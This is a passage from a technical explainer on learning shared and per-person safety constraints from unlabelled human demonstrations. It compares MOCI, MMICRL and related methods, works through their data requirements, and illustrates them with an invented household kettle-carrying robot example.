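MOCI adds hard constraints to the mixture. Shah and colleagues define C as a set of forbidden states, which is the same for all types, and write the probability of one demonstration as

$$P(\xi) = \mathbb{1}_C(\xi)\sum_{k=1}^{K} \rho_k\, \frac{e^{w_k \cdot \phi(\xi)}}{Z(C, w_k)}.$$

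The features φ and the constraints C are the same for all demonstrators, and only the weights w_k and the shares ρ_k vary by type. Each type has its own Z because the same constraint can remove a route that one type often takes and another rarely does.

The algorithm starts with random weights, equal shares and no constraints. It then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the responsibilities, using the current constraints.
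2. Set each type's share to its average responsibility.
3. Change the weights of each type in the direction

$$\sum_i q_{ik}\left(\phi(\xi_i) - \mathbb{E}_{P(\xi \mid C, w_k)}[\phi(\xi)]\right).$$

A feature gains weight if the type's demonstrations contain more of it than the model predicts, and loses weight if they contain less.

4. Among the states that no demonstration visits, find the one whose ban would raise the likelihood most. Add it to C and look for the next one, until the best improvement is at or below a threshold.

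The last step is Scobee and Sastry's greedy search, with the mixture likelihood in place of the likelihood for one type. Steps 1 to 3 can correct earlier mistakes, but the constraint set can only grow, so any state the algorithm bans in an early round, when the weights are still far from their final values, stays banned.

The threshold applies to the average improvement in log-likelihood per demonstration. If p_k is the probability that someone of type k would pass through an unvisited state, banning that state improves the average by

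$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log \sum_k \frac{q_{ik}}{1 - p_k}.$$

Suppose half the demonstrations clearly come from people who love grass and half from people who love rocks. The grass-lovers would enter one unvisited cell on 30% of their trips, and the rock-lovers would never enter it. Then Δ is half of −log 0.7, or 0.18. With a threshold of 0.05, the algorithm bans the cell for both types, although only the grass-lovers' trips provide evidence for the ban. This is the correct result if the constraint really is shared.

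Shah and colleagues write that a state becomes a constraint only if banning it makes the demonstrations more likely across all clusters simultaneously. However, the algorithm's score adds up the evidence from all clusters and doesn't check whether each one follows the constraint. No cluster could fail such a check, because banning an unvisited state never makes demonstrations less likely.

### Penalty or prohibition?

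Because MOCI learns rewards and constraints together, it can attribute an avoided place to either dislike or a prohibition. If nobody enters the play corner, the demonstrations contain fewer visits than the model predicts, so step 3 lowers the corner's weight in every round as long as the model still gives the corner some probability. Once step 4 bans the corner, the model predicts no visits and the weight stops changing. Which explanation MOCI learns therefore depends partly on which step accounts for the avoidance first.

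In an example with invented numbers, the two-route kitchen has a known cost of 1 per metre and a learned penalty for the corner that starts at 0. All the trips go around the counter, and each learning step increases the penalty by the predicted crossing rate. After ten steps, the penalty is 3.1 and the model predicts crossings on 11% of trips. Banning the corner would improve the average log-likelihood by 0.11, so an algorithm with a threshold of 0.05 adds the ban. With 30 steps instead, the penalty is 4.3 and the ban would improve the log-likelihood by only 0.04, so the algorithm leaves the corner open.

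On the 6 m detour from the earlier examples, a robot that imitates the second model would cross the corner on 42% of trips. The number of learning steps is a technical setting unrelated to the household's views on kettles.

The gridworld experiments show the same overlap, since water is both forbidden and one of the terrain features with a learned weight. MOCI banned water cells and also learned a negative weight for water for both types of expert.

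### The gridworld experiments

Shah and colleagues tested MOCI on small square grids with grass, rocks, water and ordinary ground. Simulated experts walked from the top left corner to the bottom right and could not enter water. One type of expert preferred grass and the other preferred rocks. The researchers drew ten trajectories from each type, shuffled them and removed the labels. They gave MOCI these 20 trajectories and the number of types.

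On a 6-by-6 grid, the algorithm found the water cells and gave each type a strong positive weight for its preferred terrain. It also banned several cells of ordinary ground that neither type had visited, so learning the preferences separately did not solve the coverage problem that affects pooled constraint inference.

To compare methods, the researchers used a 5-by-5 grid and measured the mean squared error between the true and learned constraints. If the model marks each cell as forbidden or allowed, this error is the proportion of cells it gets wrong.

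| Method | Constraint error | Run time relative to MOCI |
|---|---|---|
| MOCI | 0.027 | 1 |
| Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference (MLCI) | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning (ICRL) | 0.36 | 12.9 |

MLCI, introduced in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021), extends Scobee and Sastry's approach to actions with uncertain results. ICRL is the neural-network method by Malik and colleagues, first described in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020). An error of 0.25 corresponds to about six wrong cells out of 25, and an error of 0.027 to less than one.

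The researchers also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. With a single demonstration, MOCI wrongly banned many open cells. The false positive rate, the proportion of open cells it bans, fell as the researchers added demonstrations and then leveled off. Among thresholds of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 2, the highest gave the fewest false positives on this grid.

That result does not make 2 a good threshold, because a threshold that high avoids false constraints mainly by adding very few constraints, including true ones. For a single type, banning a cell improves the average log-likelihood by more than 2 only if the model predicts that at least 86% of trips pass through it. The figure is 39% for a threshold of 0.5 and 5% for a threshold of 0.05. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that too high a threshold misses real walls, but their graph of thresholds shows only the false positives.

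When the researchers kept the same 20 demonstrations but enlarged the grid from 25 to 100 cells, the false positive rate rose slightly. The number of false constraints grows faster than the rate, because even at a constant 2% the larger grid would have about four times as many. Banning an unvisited cell on a good route produces a large improvement, while banning one in a remote corner produces almost none, so false constraints tend to block the most useful shortcuts.

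### How much does the second type contribute?

The main comparison suggests that separating the two types made constraint inference far more accurate. In the paper's appendix, Shah and colleagues test this directly by running MOCI with one type and with two on the same 50 random unlabelled data sets, with otherwise identical settings.

| Average over 50 runs (standard deviation) | One type | Two types |
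|---|---|---|
| Constraint error | 0.0267 (0.0376) | 0.0233 (0.0324) |
| Forbidden cells found | 93.5% (14.1) | 95.5% (10.9) |
| Inferred bans that were correct | 85.7% (17.6) | 86.9% (15.7) |
| Open cells wrongly banned | 2.2% (2.7) | 2.1% (2.6) |
| Log-likelihood per demonstration | −203.732 (0.146) | −203.699 (0.156) |

With one type, MOCI's error is already 0.0267, which rounds to the 0.027 in the headline comparison. Adding the second type lowers it by 0.0034, about 1.5% of the total drop from MLCI's 0.25 to the two-type result. The error rates in the table are consistent with a grid of 36 cells, four of them water. On that grid, the model would get 0.96 cells wrong with one type and 0.84 with two.

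The difference is also small compared with the variation between runs. If the runs with one and two types were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.007, twice the difference. Each pair of runs used the same data, which may make the comparison more precise, but Shah and colleagues claim statistical significance only for the likelihood and describe the effect on the constraint scores as "directionally favorable".

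The two-type model improves the likelihood by only 0.033 per demonstration. Some improvement on the same data is expected even if the second type captures nothing real, because the two-type model includes the one-type model as a special case. If each run used 20 demonstrations, as in the main experiment, the second type would lower the first term of the BIC by 1.3, but its five additional parameters (four terrain weights and a share) would raise the second term by 15. The BIC would therefore favor one type, even though the demonstrations came from two.

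The formula for Δ helps explain why clustering matters so little here. In the grass-and-rocks example, the two-type model improved by 0.18 when it banned the cell. A single-type model that predicted the average visit rate of 15% would improve by 0.16. Both values are well above the 0.05 threshold, so both models add the ban. A second type changes the decision only for cells close to the threshold, or where the combined reward predicts routes very differently from the average of the types.

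The gap between MOCI and the baselines more likely comes from the reward. McPherson and colleagues compute the likelihood from a known task objective, and *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes ICRL as also taking the reward as given. Two experts with opposite tastes have no single true reward, and Shah and colleagues do not say which reward they gave the baselines. MOCI learns its reward from the demonstrations, even with only one type. Differences in thresholds and implementation could also contribute. The ablation is the cleaner comparison because it changes only the number of types.

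The second type is still useful because a model with only one type cannot represent one person's preference for walking on grass and another's for walking on rocks. The experiment supports using MOCI to learn such preferences along with constraints, but it provides little evidence that knowing the preferences helps to find the constraints.

### What MOCI cannot express

In MOCI's likelihood, the constraint indicator is outside the sum over types, so the model can represent a personal rule like Ana's only as a type with a large penalty for the corner. It also cannot exempt one person from a shared constraint. As in the pooled model, one crossing by Dov rules out the corner constraint for everyone, even if the algorithm assigns probability 1 to his trip having come from a different type.

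MOCI can also represent only hard constraints. Shah and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that an expert generally observes but occasionally breaks, which MOCI cannot represent as a constraint. Because C consists of states, the state description must include everything a rule depends on. If it records only where people are, someone who walks through the corner empty-handed makes the corner permissible for hot kettles too. Adding "carrying a hot kettle" to the state fixes this but doubles the number of states and leaves more of them unvisited.

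The number of types is fixed in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that too few types force different behaviors into one distorted reward, while too many split a single behavior. They suggest using a Dirichlet process instead, but that would bring back the sensitivity to α and the difficulty of counting types. Differences in consistency can also add types, because MOCI does not fix the overall size of its weights. A demonstrator who prefers grass but acts less consistently can appear as a separate type, with the same preferences as others who prefer grass but smaller weights. Two sets of preferences, each at two levels of consistency, would need four types.

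MOCI assigns each trajectory to a type separately, so a type need not correspond to a person. Ana's trips can belong to one type on a quiet evening and another when she is in a hurry. Even if we gave each type its own constraint set, by moving the indicator inside the sum, we would still have to determine which types describe Ana.

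## What if nobody recorded who gave each demonstration?

A kitchen camera might record hundreds of kettle trips without anyone noting who made them. The demonstrators' identities are then latent, meaning they influence the data but do not appear in it. But the robot may not need names. If it can tell that some trips come from a kind of person who never takes a hot kettle through the play corner, it can learn one set of constraints for that kind of person and another for everyone else. MOCI cannot do this because all its types share one constraint set.

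Qiao, Liu and colleagues developed MMICRL for this case in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations* (2023). Their motivating example is traffic, where trucks and cars keep different distances and recordings often don't include the type of vehicle. MMICRL is nearly the reverse of MOCI. Its likelihood contains one reward for everybody and a separate constraint function for each type, so it attributes every difference between types to constraints. If some people go around the corner only because they dislike stepping over toys, MMICRL represents their dislike as a limit on what they may do.

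### Identifying types from single actions

Earlier work on unlabelled demonstrations aimed to imitate people without inferring their constraints. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, built on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a discriminator can no longer tell its behavior from the demonstrations. They gave the policy an additional input, a code c that stands for the type. A policy could simply ignore the code, so a second network Q tries to guess it from the policy's behavior, and the policy earns more when Q guesses correctly. This raises a lower limit on the mutual information I between code and trajectory, a measure of how much one reveals about the other:

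$$\mathbb{E}[\log Q(c \mid \tau)] + H(c) \le I(c; \tau),$$

where τ is a trajectory and H(c) is the entropy of the code, which measures how varied the codes are.

Whole trajectories took too much computation to process, especially as sequences of images, so Li and colleagues gave Q only one state and action at a time. In their simplest test, an agent moved around a plane in one of three circular patterns, and InfoGAIL separated the patterns without labels. Each observation contained the agent's last five positions, so even a single observation included part of the circle.

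Kitchen habits can be harder to recognize. Suppose two types of demonstrator are equally common. The careful type never carries a hot kettle through the corner, and the ordinary type has no such rule and goes around the counter on 27% of trips, as in the earlier examples. A trip has ten steps, and the types differ only in the step where they choose a route. (This and the other kitchen calculations in this section are invented.) When someone goes around the counter, that step raises the probability of the careful type from 50% to 79%, but each of the other nine steps, on its own, leaves it at 50%. Averaging the ten probabilities gives 53%, while multiplying the evidence from all ten steps gives 79%, because the other nine each contribute a factor of 1.

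Qiao and colleagues make the same objection to judging single actions, since different agents can behave alike in some situations or at some moments. A code that can change from step to step may also represent something other than the person. *Directed-Info GAIL* (2018) deliberately uses such codes to represent sub-tasks within one demonstration. In the kitchen, such a code might separate pouring from carrying without identifying who is holding the kettle.

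### How MMICRL works

MMICRL starts with a chosen number of types and repeats five steps:

1. An imitation policy for each type generates trajectories. The algorithm chose the type, so it knows the label of each of these trajectories.
2. A density model learns from them how often each type z visits a state s and takes an action a there, written p(s, a | z).
3. The algorithm assigns each real demonstration to the type that gives it the highest total log density:

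$$\hat z(\tau) = \arg\max_z \sum_{(s,a) \in \tau} \log p(s, a \mid z).$$

4. A neural network estimates the permissibility φ(s, a | z), the probability that an action is safe for type z. Training raises this value for actions in the type's demonstrations and lowers it for actions that the type's imitation policy takes.
5. Each policy learns to earn reward within its type's constraints while staying distinguishable from the other types' policies.

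The process ends when the imitation policies reproduce the demonstrations. Step 1 requires many practice runs, and *Learning a Multi-Modal Policy via Imitating Demonstrations with Mixed Behaviors* (2019) states that this requirement makes related methods hard to use in many realistic applications. Without a simulator, a household robot would have to practice carrying kettles before it had learned the safety constraints.

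The density model relies on a theorem that only one policy can produce a given long-run pattern of states and actions, so two types with different policies must have different densities. But the theorem applies to the complete pattern, and one trip around the counter is a tiny sample of it.

Adding up log densities can also make one decision look like several. Suppose the counter route passes through three cells that the corner route does not. The careful type visits each cell about 3.7 times as often as the ordinary type, so the sum counts a single trip as three pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 3.7. But the person made only one choice, which determined all three cells. If the types are equally common, this doesn't change which one is more probable, but the resulting probability of 98% is much too high. A model of each type's choices, π(a | s, z), would count the decision only once.

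### Keeping the types apart

Step 5 is meant to make behavior varied across types but predictable once the type is known. *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) had already pursued this aim for imitation. In MMICRL, each policy maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi(\cdot \mid z)}[r(\tau)] + \alpha_1 H[\pi(\tau)] - \alpha_2 H[\pi(\tau \mid z)],$$

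subject to the type's constraints. The first entropy measures the variety of trajectories when the type is unknown, and the second measures the variety within one type. The weights α₁ and α₂ set the balance. Qiao and colleagues show that this amounts to adding α₁ log p(z | τ) to the reward, a penalty that is smaller the more clearly a trajectory belongs to its type.

Such a penalty can exaggerate differences between people. In the kitchen, when the types are equally common, a trip around the counter has only a 21% probability of coming from the ordinary type. With α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0 and no constraint, the ordinary type's policy receives an extra penalty of 1.55 for that trip. The policy then crosses the corner on 93% of trips instead of 73%, which is riskier than the behavior it imitates.

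Qiao and colleagues were concerned that early in training, when the density model is still inaccurate, the penalty could become so large that the policy would respond more to the density estimate than to the reward. They replaced the penalty with a contrastive term. For each trajectory assigned to a type, the algorithm selects the state-action pair that is most typical of that type and least typical of the others. The policy then earns more for behavior that resembles the pairs selected for its own type than for behavior that resembles another type's. This avoids the extreme penalties, but it still rewards policies for being different from one another.

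### Gridworlds and simulated robots

The first tests used four maps of 7 by 7 cells. Three maps had two types of agent, and the fourth had three types. All agents took the shortest path that their own constraints allowed. Methods with a single constraint function recovered only one type's constraints. MMICRL recovered different constraints for each type, and its policies always reached the goal and broke a constraint in at most 10% of runs.

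Qiao and colleagues also built a version that identifies types from single state-action pairs, as InfoGAIL does. On one map, its two policies never broke a constraint, but one reached the goal in only a third of runs and the other never reached it. A violation rate is only informative alongside a task completion rate.

The number of types allowed also mattered. MMICRL still worked when the researchers allowed three types but only two existed. When they allowed two and three existed, it got one type's constraint wrong, and repeating the experiment did not help. It is therefore safer to allow too many types than too few, at least on these small maps.

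The next tests used four simulated robots. For each robot, one type moved forward and the other backward, with opposite limits on position. The table shows how often each type's learned policy broke that type's constraint.

| Method | Half-cheetah | Ant | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint function for all | 100% / 50% | 0% / 67% | 79% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Types from single actions | 25% / 93% | 34% / 37% | 73% / 100% | 100% / 0% |
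| Types from whole trajectories | 33% / 34% | 0% / 0% | 71% / 34% | 52% / 50% |
| Full MMICRL, with the contrastive term | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 55% / 28% | 31% / 25% |

The second and third rows give the fairest test of action-level against trajectory-level identification, because the full method also changes how the policies learn. Averaged over the two types, using whole trajectories reduced violations for three robots and made almost no difference for the walker (51% against 50%). Adding the contrastive term lowered the average further for every robot except the ant, which already had no violations. Qiao and colleagues trained each method only three times and reported a spread of around 20 percentage points for the swimmer and the walker, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

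Full MMICRL still broke constraints in 25% to 55% of runs with the swimmer and the walker, which would be unacceptable for a robot carrying boiling water. The limits for these robots were at positions of only ±0.01 and ±0.1, compared with ±3 for the other two, which may have made them harder to respect.

These tests were also easier than a kitchen in that the types moved in opposite directions, so almost every step of a trajectory helped to identify them. People who share a home use the same doors and stove, and they may differ only when they reach the play corner.

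### Wrong labels and highway driving

Wrong initial assignments could lead to wrong constraints, which would produce wrong policies and then more wrong assignments. To test for this, Qiao and colleagues deliberately misassigned 20% of the demonstrations in the first round of training. The algorithm recovered, and the early errors had little effect on the final results.

The wrong labels were random and temporary, since MMICRL reassigns every demonstration in each later round. An ordinary person's trip around the counter is a more persistent problem. It looks exactly like a careful person's trip, so repeating the assignment gives the same result.

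A final test used a driving environment based on HighD, a set of drone recordings of vehicles on German highways. One type of car had to stay at least 20 m from other cars and the other at least 40 m. The policies learned for the first type kept more than 20 m away, and those for the second mostly kept more than 40 m. Qiao and colleagues call the results preliminary and report only the distribution of distances, so the experiment doesn't show how many demonstrations the algorithm assigned correctly.

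### When careful people are rare

MMICRL assumes a uniform prior, meaning that all types are equally common before the robot sees any behavior. Suppose instead that only 5% of people always avoid the play corner, and that each person makes the same number of trips. After one trip around the counter, the probability that it came from the careful type is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.269} \approx 0.16.$$

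Ordinary people make most of the careful-looking trips because there are so many of them. If the robot knows that the same person made three trips, all around the counter, the probability is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.269^3} \approx 0.73.$$

| Trips known to be one person's, all around the counter | Careful type, if 5% of people are careful | Careful type, with a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
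| 1 | 16% | 79% |
| 2 | 42% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 98% |
| 5 | 97% | over 99% |

Without labels, three trips around the counter are three separate cases with a probability of 16% each. The labels only need to show that the same person made all three trips, not who that person was. The robot could know this without names, perhaps because it saw them stay in the kitchen all evening. If one of the trips was someone else's, the person has only two careful trips and the probability falls to 42%.

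MMICRL also makes hard assignments, counting each demonstration fully toward one type even when the evidence is nearly balanced. Suppose 100 people make one trip each, and the robot already has accurate models of how both types behave. About 31 trips go around the counter, five by careful people and 26 by ordinary people. With a uniform prior, the algorithm assigns all 31 to the careful type, making careful people seem about six times as common as they are.

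The ordinary type is left with 69 trips, all through the corner. Because none of them goes around the counter, a constraint learner would wrongly infer that a constraint keeps these people from taking that safer route.

Even with the correct prior of 5%, each trip around the counter has only a 16% probability of being careful, so a hard assignment still fails by putting all 100 trips in the ordinary type and none in the careful type. Expectation-maximization avoids both errors by splitting each trip around the counter between the types, 16% to careful and 84% to ordinary.

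Counting one decision as several distorts the result further. If the counter route has three distinctive cells, a density model with the correct prior would give a probability of 73% after one trip, when it should take three trips to reach that figure.

### Partial labels and unequal types

Most work on correcting for uneven types concerns imitation. *Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) extends InfoGAIL to cases where some behaviors are rare and people have labelled 0.5% to 2% of the data. The method learns how common each type is during training. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect), the match between the policy's behaviors and the true types averaged 0.79 across five simulated tasks, against 0.57 for InfoGAIL with a uniform prior.

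Most of this gain probably came from the labels. A version without the technique for learning the types' shares still averaged 0.75. A comparison method that used labels for all the data averaged only 0.66. Fu and colleagues suggest that common behaviors may have dominated its training. The small labelled sample used by Fu and colleagues' method contained equal amounts of every behavior.

That balance would be hard to achieve in a home. In a task where a robot arm reaches for one of six targets, labelling 0.1% of the data meant labelling two episodes per behavior, so 0.5% would be about ten. In the most uneven version of this task, the rarest behaviors had about two episodes each in the whole unlabelled set. The match score fell by 0.08 from the least uneven version, but the algorithm probably had more labelled than unlabelled examples of the rarest behavior. To label ten trips by the careful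 type, someone would already have to know who is careful. The method also needs a fixed number of types and labelled examples of each.

A later paper, *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots* (2025), deals with a similar imbalance, since dogs walk far more than they jump. Its method runs a classifier on the unlabelled data and uses the average prediction as the new estimate of each behavior's share. In the example with 100 kettle trips, a classifier that starts from a uniform prior would estimate that 24% of people are careful. If the robot already had an accurate model of each type and recomputed the predictions with each new estimate, the share would fall to 17% on the next pass and eventually to 5%. The paper deals with behaviors and doesn't infer constraints.

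MMICRL could use partial labels with a simple change to its assignment step. The algorithm could add up the log densities over all trips known to be one person's and assign those trips together. This treats the person as always belonging to one type, so it would work for Ana's lasting habits but not for a rule she follows only when the child is awake, unless the state records whether the child is awake. Trips without a label could still be assigned as usual.

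### Learning a shared rule separately for each type

MMICRL has no component for constraints that all types share. If every type follows a rule, the algorithm has to learn it separately from each type's demonstrations, and the rare types have few. Suppose everyone in the home keeps hot kettles off a low table, and a person without this rule would put the kettle there on 20% of trips. In 40 trips by people of both types, the kettle never ends up on the table. Together, these trips are about 7,500 times more probable with the rule than without it.

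If only two of the 40 trips belong to the careful type, the ratio for that type is 1.6. The robot could then have good evidence of the table rule for ordinary people and almost none for careful ones. MMICRL uses one neural network with the type as an input, so some of what it learns about one type may carry over to another. But the objective doesn't require the network to separate a rule shared by all types from the rules specific to each type.

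The highway test has the same structure. Both types of car stay at least 20 m from others, and one type keeps an extra 20 m. A model with a shared part could learn the 20 m rule from all the cars and use the more cautious ones to estimate the extra distance. MMICRL learns two separate limits, which don't help predict how a third type would behave.

No published method appears to infer both common and type-specific constraints from unlabelled demonstrations. MOCI, by Shah and colleagues, infers only common constraints. The reward network distillation by Chen and colleagues needs labelled demonstrations and learns only rewards.

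One way to add a common part to MMICRL, offered here only as an illustration, would be to write the permissibility as a product:

$$\phi(s, a \mid z) = \phi_0(s, a)\, \phi_z(s, a).$$

The model would learn φ₀ from all the demonstrations, and a penalty would keep φ_z close to 1 unless the type's own demonstrations supported lowering it. The model would then learn the table rule from all 40 trips. But φ_z cannot exceed 1, so it could add prohibitions for a type but could not exempt that type from the household's rules. If Dov may carry the kettle through a corner that is closed to everyone else, the model would have to leave that prohibition out of φ₀ and learn it separately for every other type.

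## How many demonstrations does each model need?

A robot could record 1,000 kettle trips and still know very little about who keeps hot kettles out of the play corner. Perhaps Ana made nearly all the trips, or the child was hardly ever there. A single count of demonstrations hides such gaps, so it helps to count four things separately:

- **Trips per person** determine how well the robot knows one person's habits.
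- **The number of people** determines how well it knows the differences between people, and how far it can trust a guess about someone new.
- **The variety of tasks** determines how much of the home the demonstrations cover. Good coverage is the main protection against false constraints.
- **Occurrences of the relevant situation** are the trips on which a rule could have changed what someone did. If a rule applies only while the child is in the corner, all other trips are silent about it.

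### What each kind of model needs most

A pooled model benefits most from varied tasks. Besides their strict condition for identifying a constraint completely, Kim and colleagues prove a more modest result. It assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution and that the learner chooses from a finite list of F candidate constraints. For every candidate, the learner has to estimate the average difference in cost between its own behavior and the experts'. To get all these averages right to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, it needs a number of tasks on the order of

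$$\frac{(2T)^2}{\varepsilon^2} \log\frac{F}{\delta},$$

where T is the number of steps in a demonstration. A longer list of candidates adds little, because F appears only inside the logarithm, but halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard worst-case bound. With 20 candidate rules, ten-step trips, costs between −1 and 1 per step and an allowed error of 1 over the whole trip, the inequality gives about 5,300 tasks for 95% confidence. Real problems can need far fewer tasks, and in the maze experiment ten goals were enough to recover the walls approximately. The theorem covers only the number of tasks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore errors from having a limited number of demonstrations of each task.

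Coverage is especially difficult when there are several demonstrators. Of the 18 approaches Liu and colleagues list, six are for demonstrations that reveal only part of the environment, and none of those six handles more than one agent. A household robot has to deal with both partial demonstrations and multiple agents.

A hierarchical model is limited mainly by the number of people. Suppose the robot knows exactly how much clearance each of four people leaves on average, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.1 m. (The kitchen figures in this section are again invented.) If average clearances follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation in the wider population runs from 0.06 to 0.37 m. More trips by the same four people would not narrow this interval, because the robot already knows their averages exactly. With 30 people and the same standard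 deviation, it would run from 0.08 to 0.13 m.

Exemptions are harder still, because if one person in 20 is exempt from a common rule, the robot has to observe 59 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one who is exempt. Estimating how often people depart from a rule therefore requires data from many homes, or on many rules in one home.

The number of trips per person matters most for someone unusual. In the earlier clearance example, the group counted as nine extra trips at 0.5 m, so for a person who actually keeps 0.9 m away, the estimate is still 5 cm too low on average after 63 trips.

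MOCI depends on coverage in the same way as a pooled model, whereas MMICRL depends on the number of demonstrations from the rarest type.

### A rule that applies on 5% of trips

Suppose the child is in the play corner on 5% of kettle trips. The chance that the child is not there on any of n trips is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So the robot needs 59 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing the situation at least once.

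Seeing it once is weak evidence of a rule. Each trip around the counter while the child is there is 3.7 times as probable under a strict rule as without one. Two such trips give odds of 14 to 1 and three give 51 to 1, so three is the smallest number that takes the odds above 20 to 1. At 5%, three occurrences take 60 trips on average. (The figures 59 and 60 answer different questions and are close only by coincidence.)

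If the rule is shared, the 60 trips can come from the whole household, for example 15 from each of the four people. If each person may have their own rule, the evidence for it has to come from that person's trips, so four personal rules take about 240 trips.

These totals depend on five assumptions: a rule and no rule are equally likely beforehand, β = 1, the routes are 2 m and 3 m long, the robot knows the reward, and the only alternative to a strict rule is no rule. The table changes one at a time.

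| Assumption | Occurrences needed for 20 to 1 | Average trips for one rule | For four personal rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 60 | 240 |
| Prior probability of a rule is 20% | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| Prior probability of a rule is 1% | 6 | 120 | 480 |
| People are less consistent (β = 0.2) | 4 | 80 | 320 |
| The alternative is a dislike with a penalty of 2 | 10 | 200 | 800 |
| The counter route is 6 m long | 1 | 20 | 80 |
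| The child is there on 1% of trips | 3 | 300 | 1,200 |

The number of occurrences needed depends on the alternative being ruled out. Ruling out chance takes three, but ruling out a moderate dislike takes ten, because someone with that dislike goes around the counter on 73% of trips anyway.

Sixty trips also include three with the child in the corner only on average. The chance of getting at least three is 58%, and raising it to 95% takes 124 trips. If all four people made 124 trips each, or 496 in total, the chance that every one of them had met the situation at least three times would still be only 82%. People also share the work unequally. If Dov makes one in 20 of the household's kettle trips, the household has to make 1,200 trips before he reaches 60.

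The calculation also assumes that the child's presence is independent from one trip to the next. If the child spends whole evenings in the corner and is then away for weeks, the robot may wait much longer to see the child for the first time, and then see the child on ten trips in a row.

Pooling saves trips only if the rule is shared, and 60 trips are too few to establish that. After 15 trips each, there is a 46% chance that the robot has never seen a given person carry the kettle past the child. On average, it would have no relevant observation for nearly two of the four people. A 95% chance of seeing all four do this at least once requires 86 trips each, or 344 in total. Pooling therefore saves much less when the robot must learn whether the rule is shared than when this is given in advance.

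### Clustering trajectories without labels

If nobody recorded who made each trip, the robot also needs enough data to sort the trips into types. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, prove how much data is sufficient for a related problem, in which each trajectory comes from one of K unknown Markov chains or Markov decision processes (MDPs) and the learner has to recover which one. A Markov chain has states and transition probabilities but no choice of actions.

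Their algorithm first looks at what tends to follow each state and action across all trajectories, and uses this to find the few directions in which the types differ. It then measures the distance between every two trajectories along those directions and groups the close ones. From the groups it estimates each type's transition probabilities, and it uses these estimates to classify the remaining trajectories. With N trajectories for each of the first two stages, each of length T, it recovers every label with probability at least 1 − δ if, apart from constants and some logarithmic factors,

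$$N \ge \frac{K^2 S \log(1/\delta)}{f_{\min}^2\, \alpha^3\, \Delta^8}, \qquad T \ge \frac{K^{3/2}\, t_{\text{mix}}}{\alpha^3\, \Delta^6}.$$

S is the number of states and f_min is the share of the rarest type. Every two types must have next-state probabilities that differ by at least Δ in some situation, and α is a lower limit on how often each type is in that situation. The mixing time t_mix is roughly the number of steps after which a trajectory no longer depends on where it began.

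Because of these exponents, the number of trajectories sufficient for clustering grows quickly when one type is rare or the types seldom differ. If the rarest type makes up 5% of trajectories instead of 50%, that number grows by a factor of 100. If the types differ only while the child is in the corner, and the child is there a tenth as often, the sufficient number and length of trajectories both grow by a factor of 1,000.

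The size of the difference matters even more. If one person never crosses the corner and another crosses on 73% of trips, the distance between their next-state probabilities is 1.03 at the point where the routes divide. If the first person instead dislikes the corner but crosses on 27% of trips, the distance falls to 0.65, which by the formula takes about 40 times as many trajectories, each 16 times as long. Kausik and colleagues call the dependence on these quantities conservative. The formula also leaves out the constants, so it shows how the sufficient amount of data grows but not how many trips would be enough for a household.

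The version with actions cannot separate Ana from Ben because it requires the same action to have different effects for different types, and a step to the left moves everyone to the left. To apply the theorem to people in one kitchen, a modeller would have to discard the actions and treat each person's sequence of states as a Markov chain. Differences in habit would then appear as differences in the probabilities of moving from one state to another.

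A single kettle trip would still be too short. The algorithm cuts each trajectory into four equal segments and compares the second with the fourth, so a trajectory provides information about the choice at the corner only if the person faces it in both segments. The robot would need long recordings, each known to show only one person.

In the experiment, 1,000 trajectories came from two versions of a 64-cell grid, one of which tended to push the agent toward the worst neighboring cell. The mixing time was about 25 steps, and the clustering improved sharply once trajectories were 60 to 70 steps long. The complete method labelled 96.6% of trajectories correctly, compared with 73.2% for expectation-maximization from random starting values. The agent followed the same policy in both grids, so the experiment tested differences between environments but not differences in how people behave. It also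 only labelled the trajectories, and learning constraints for each type would take further data.

### Learning a prior from other tasks

Meta-learning reduces the data needed for a new task by learning from many related tasks first. Two papers apply it to rewards, but not constraints. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned a prior over rewards from demonstrations of other tasks. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) described a method that learns from unlabelled demonstrations of many tasks and can then infer a new task's reward from a single demonstration.

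Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, extend the idea to constraints. Each task has its own reward, costs and budget, and the learner has to infer the reward and the costs together. It keeps two sets of common starting values, θ for the reward network and ω for the cost network. For a new task i, it moves θ one step in the direction that makes the demonstration more probable, and then chooses the cost parameters

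$$\eta_i = \arg\min_\eta \left[ G_i(\eta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \eta - \omega \rVert^2 \right],$$

where G_i measures how poorly the costs fit the demonstration. During training, the learner tests these adapted values on further demonstrations of the same task, and changes θ and ω so that the next adaptation works better.

The second term pulls each task's costs toward the common values, much as partial pooling does with people. In partial pooling the pull weakens as data accumulate, but G_i averages over the demonstrations instead of adding them up, so this pull is as strong after 100 trips as after one unless the modeller lowers λ.

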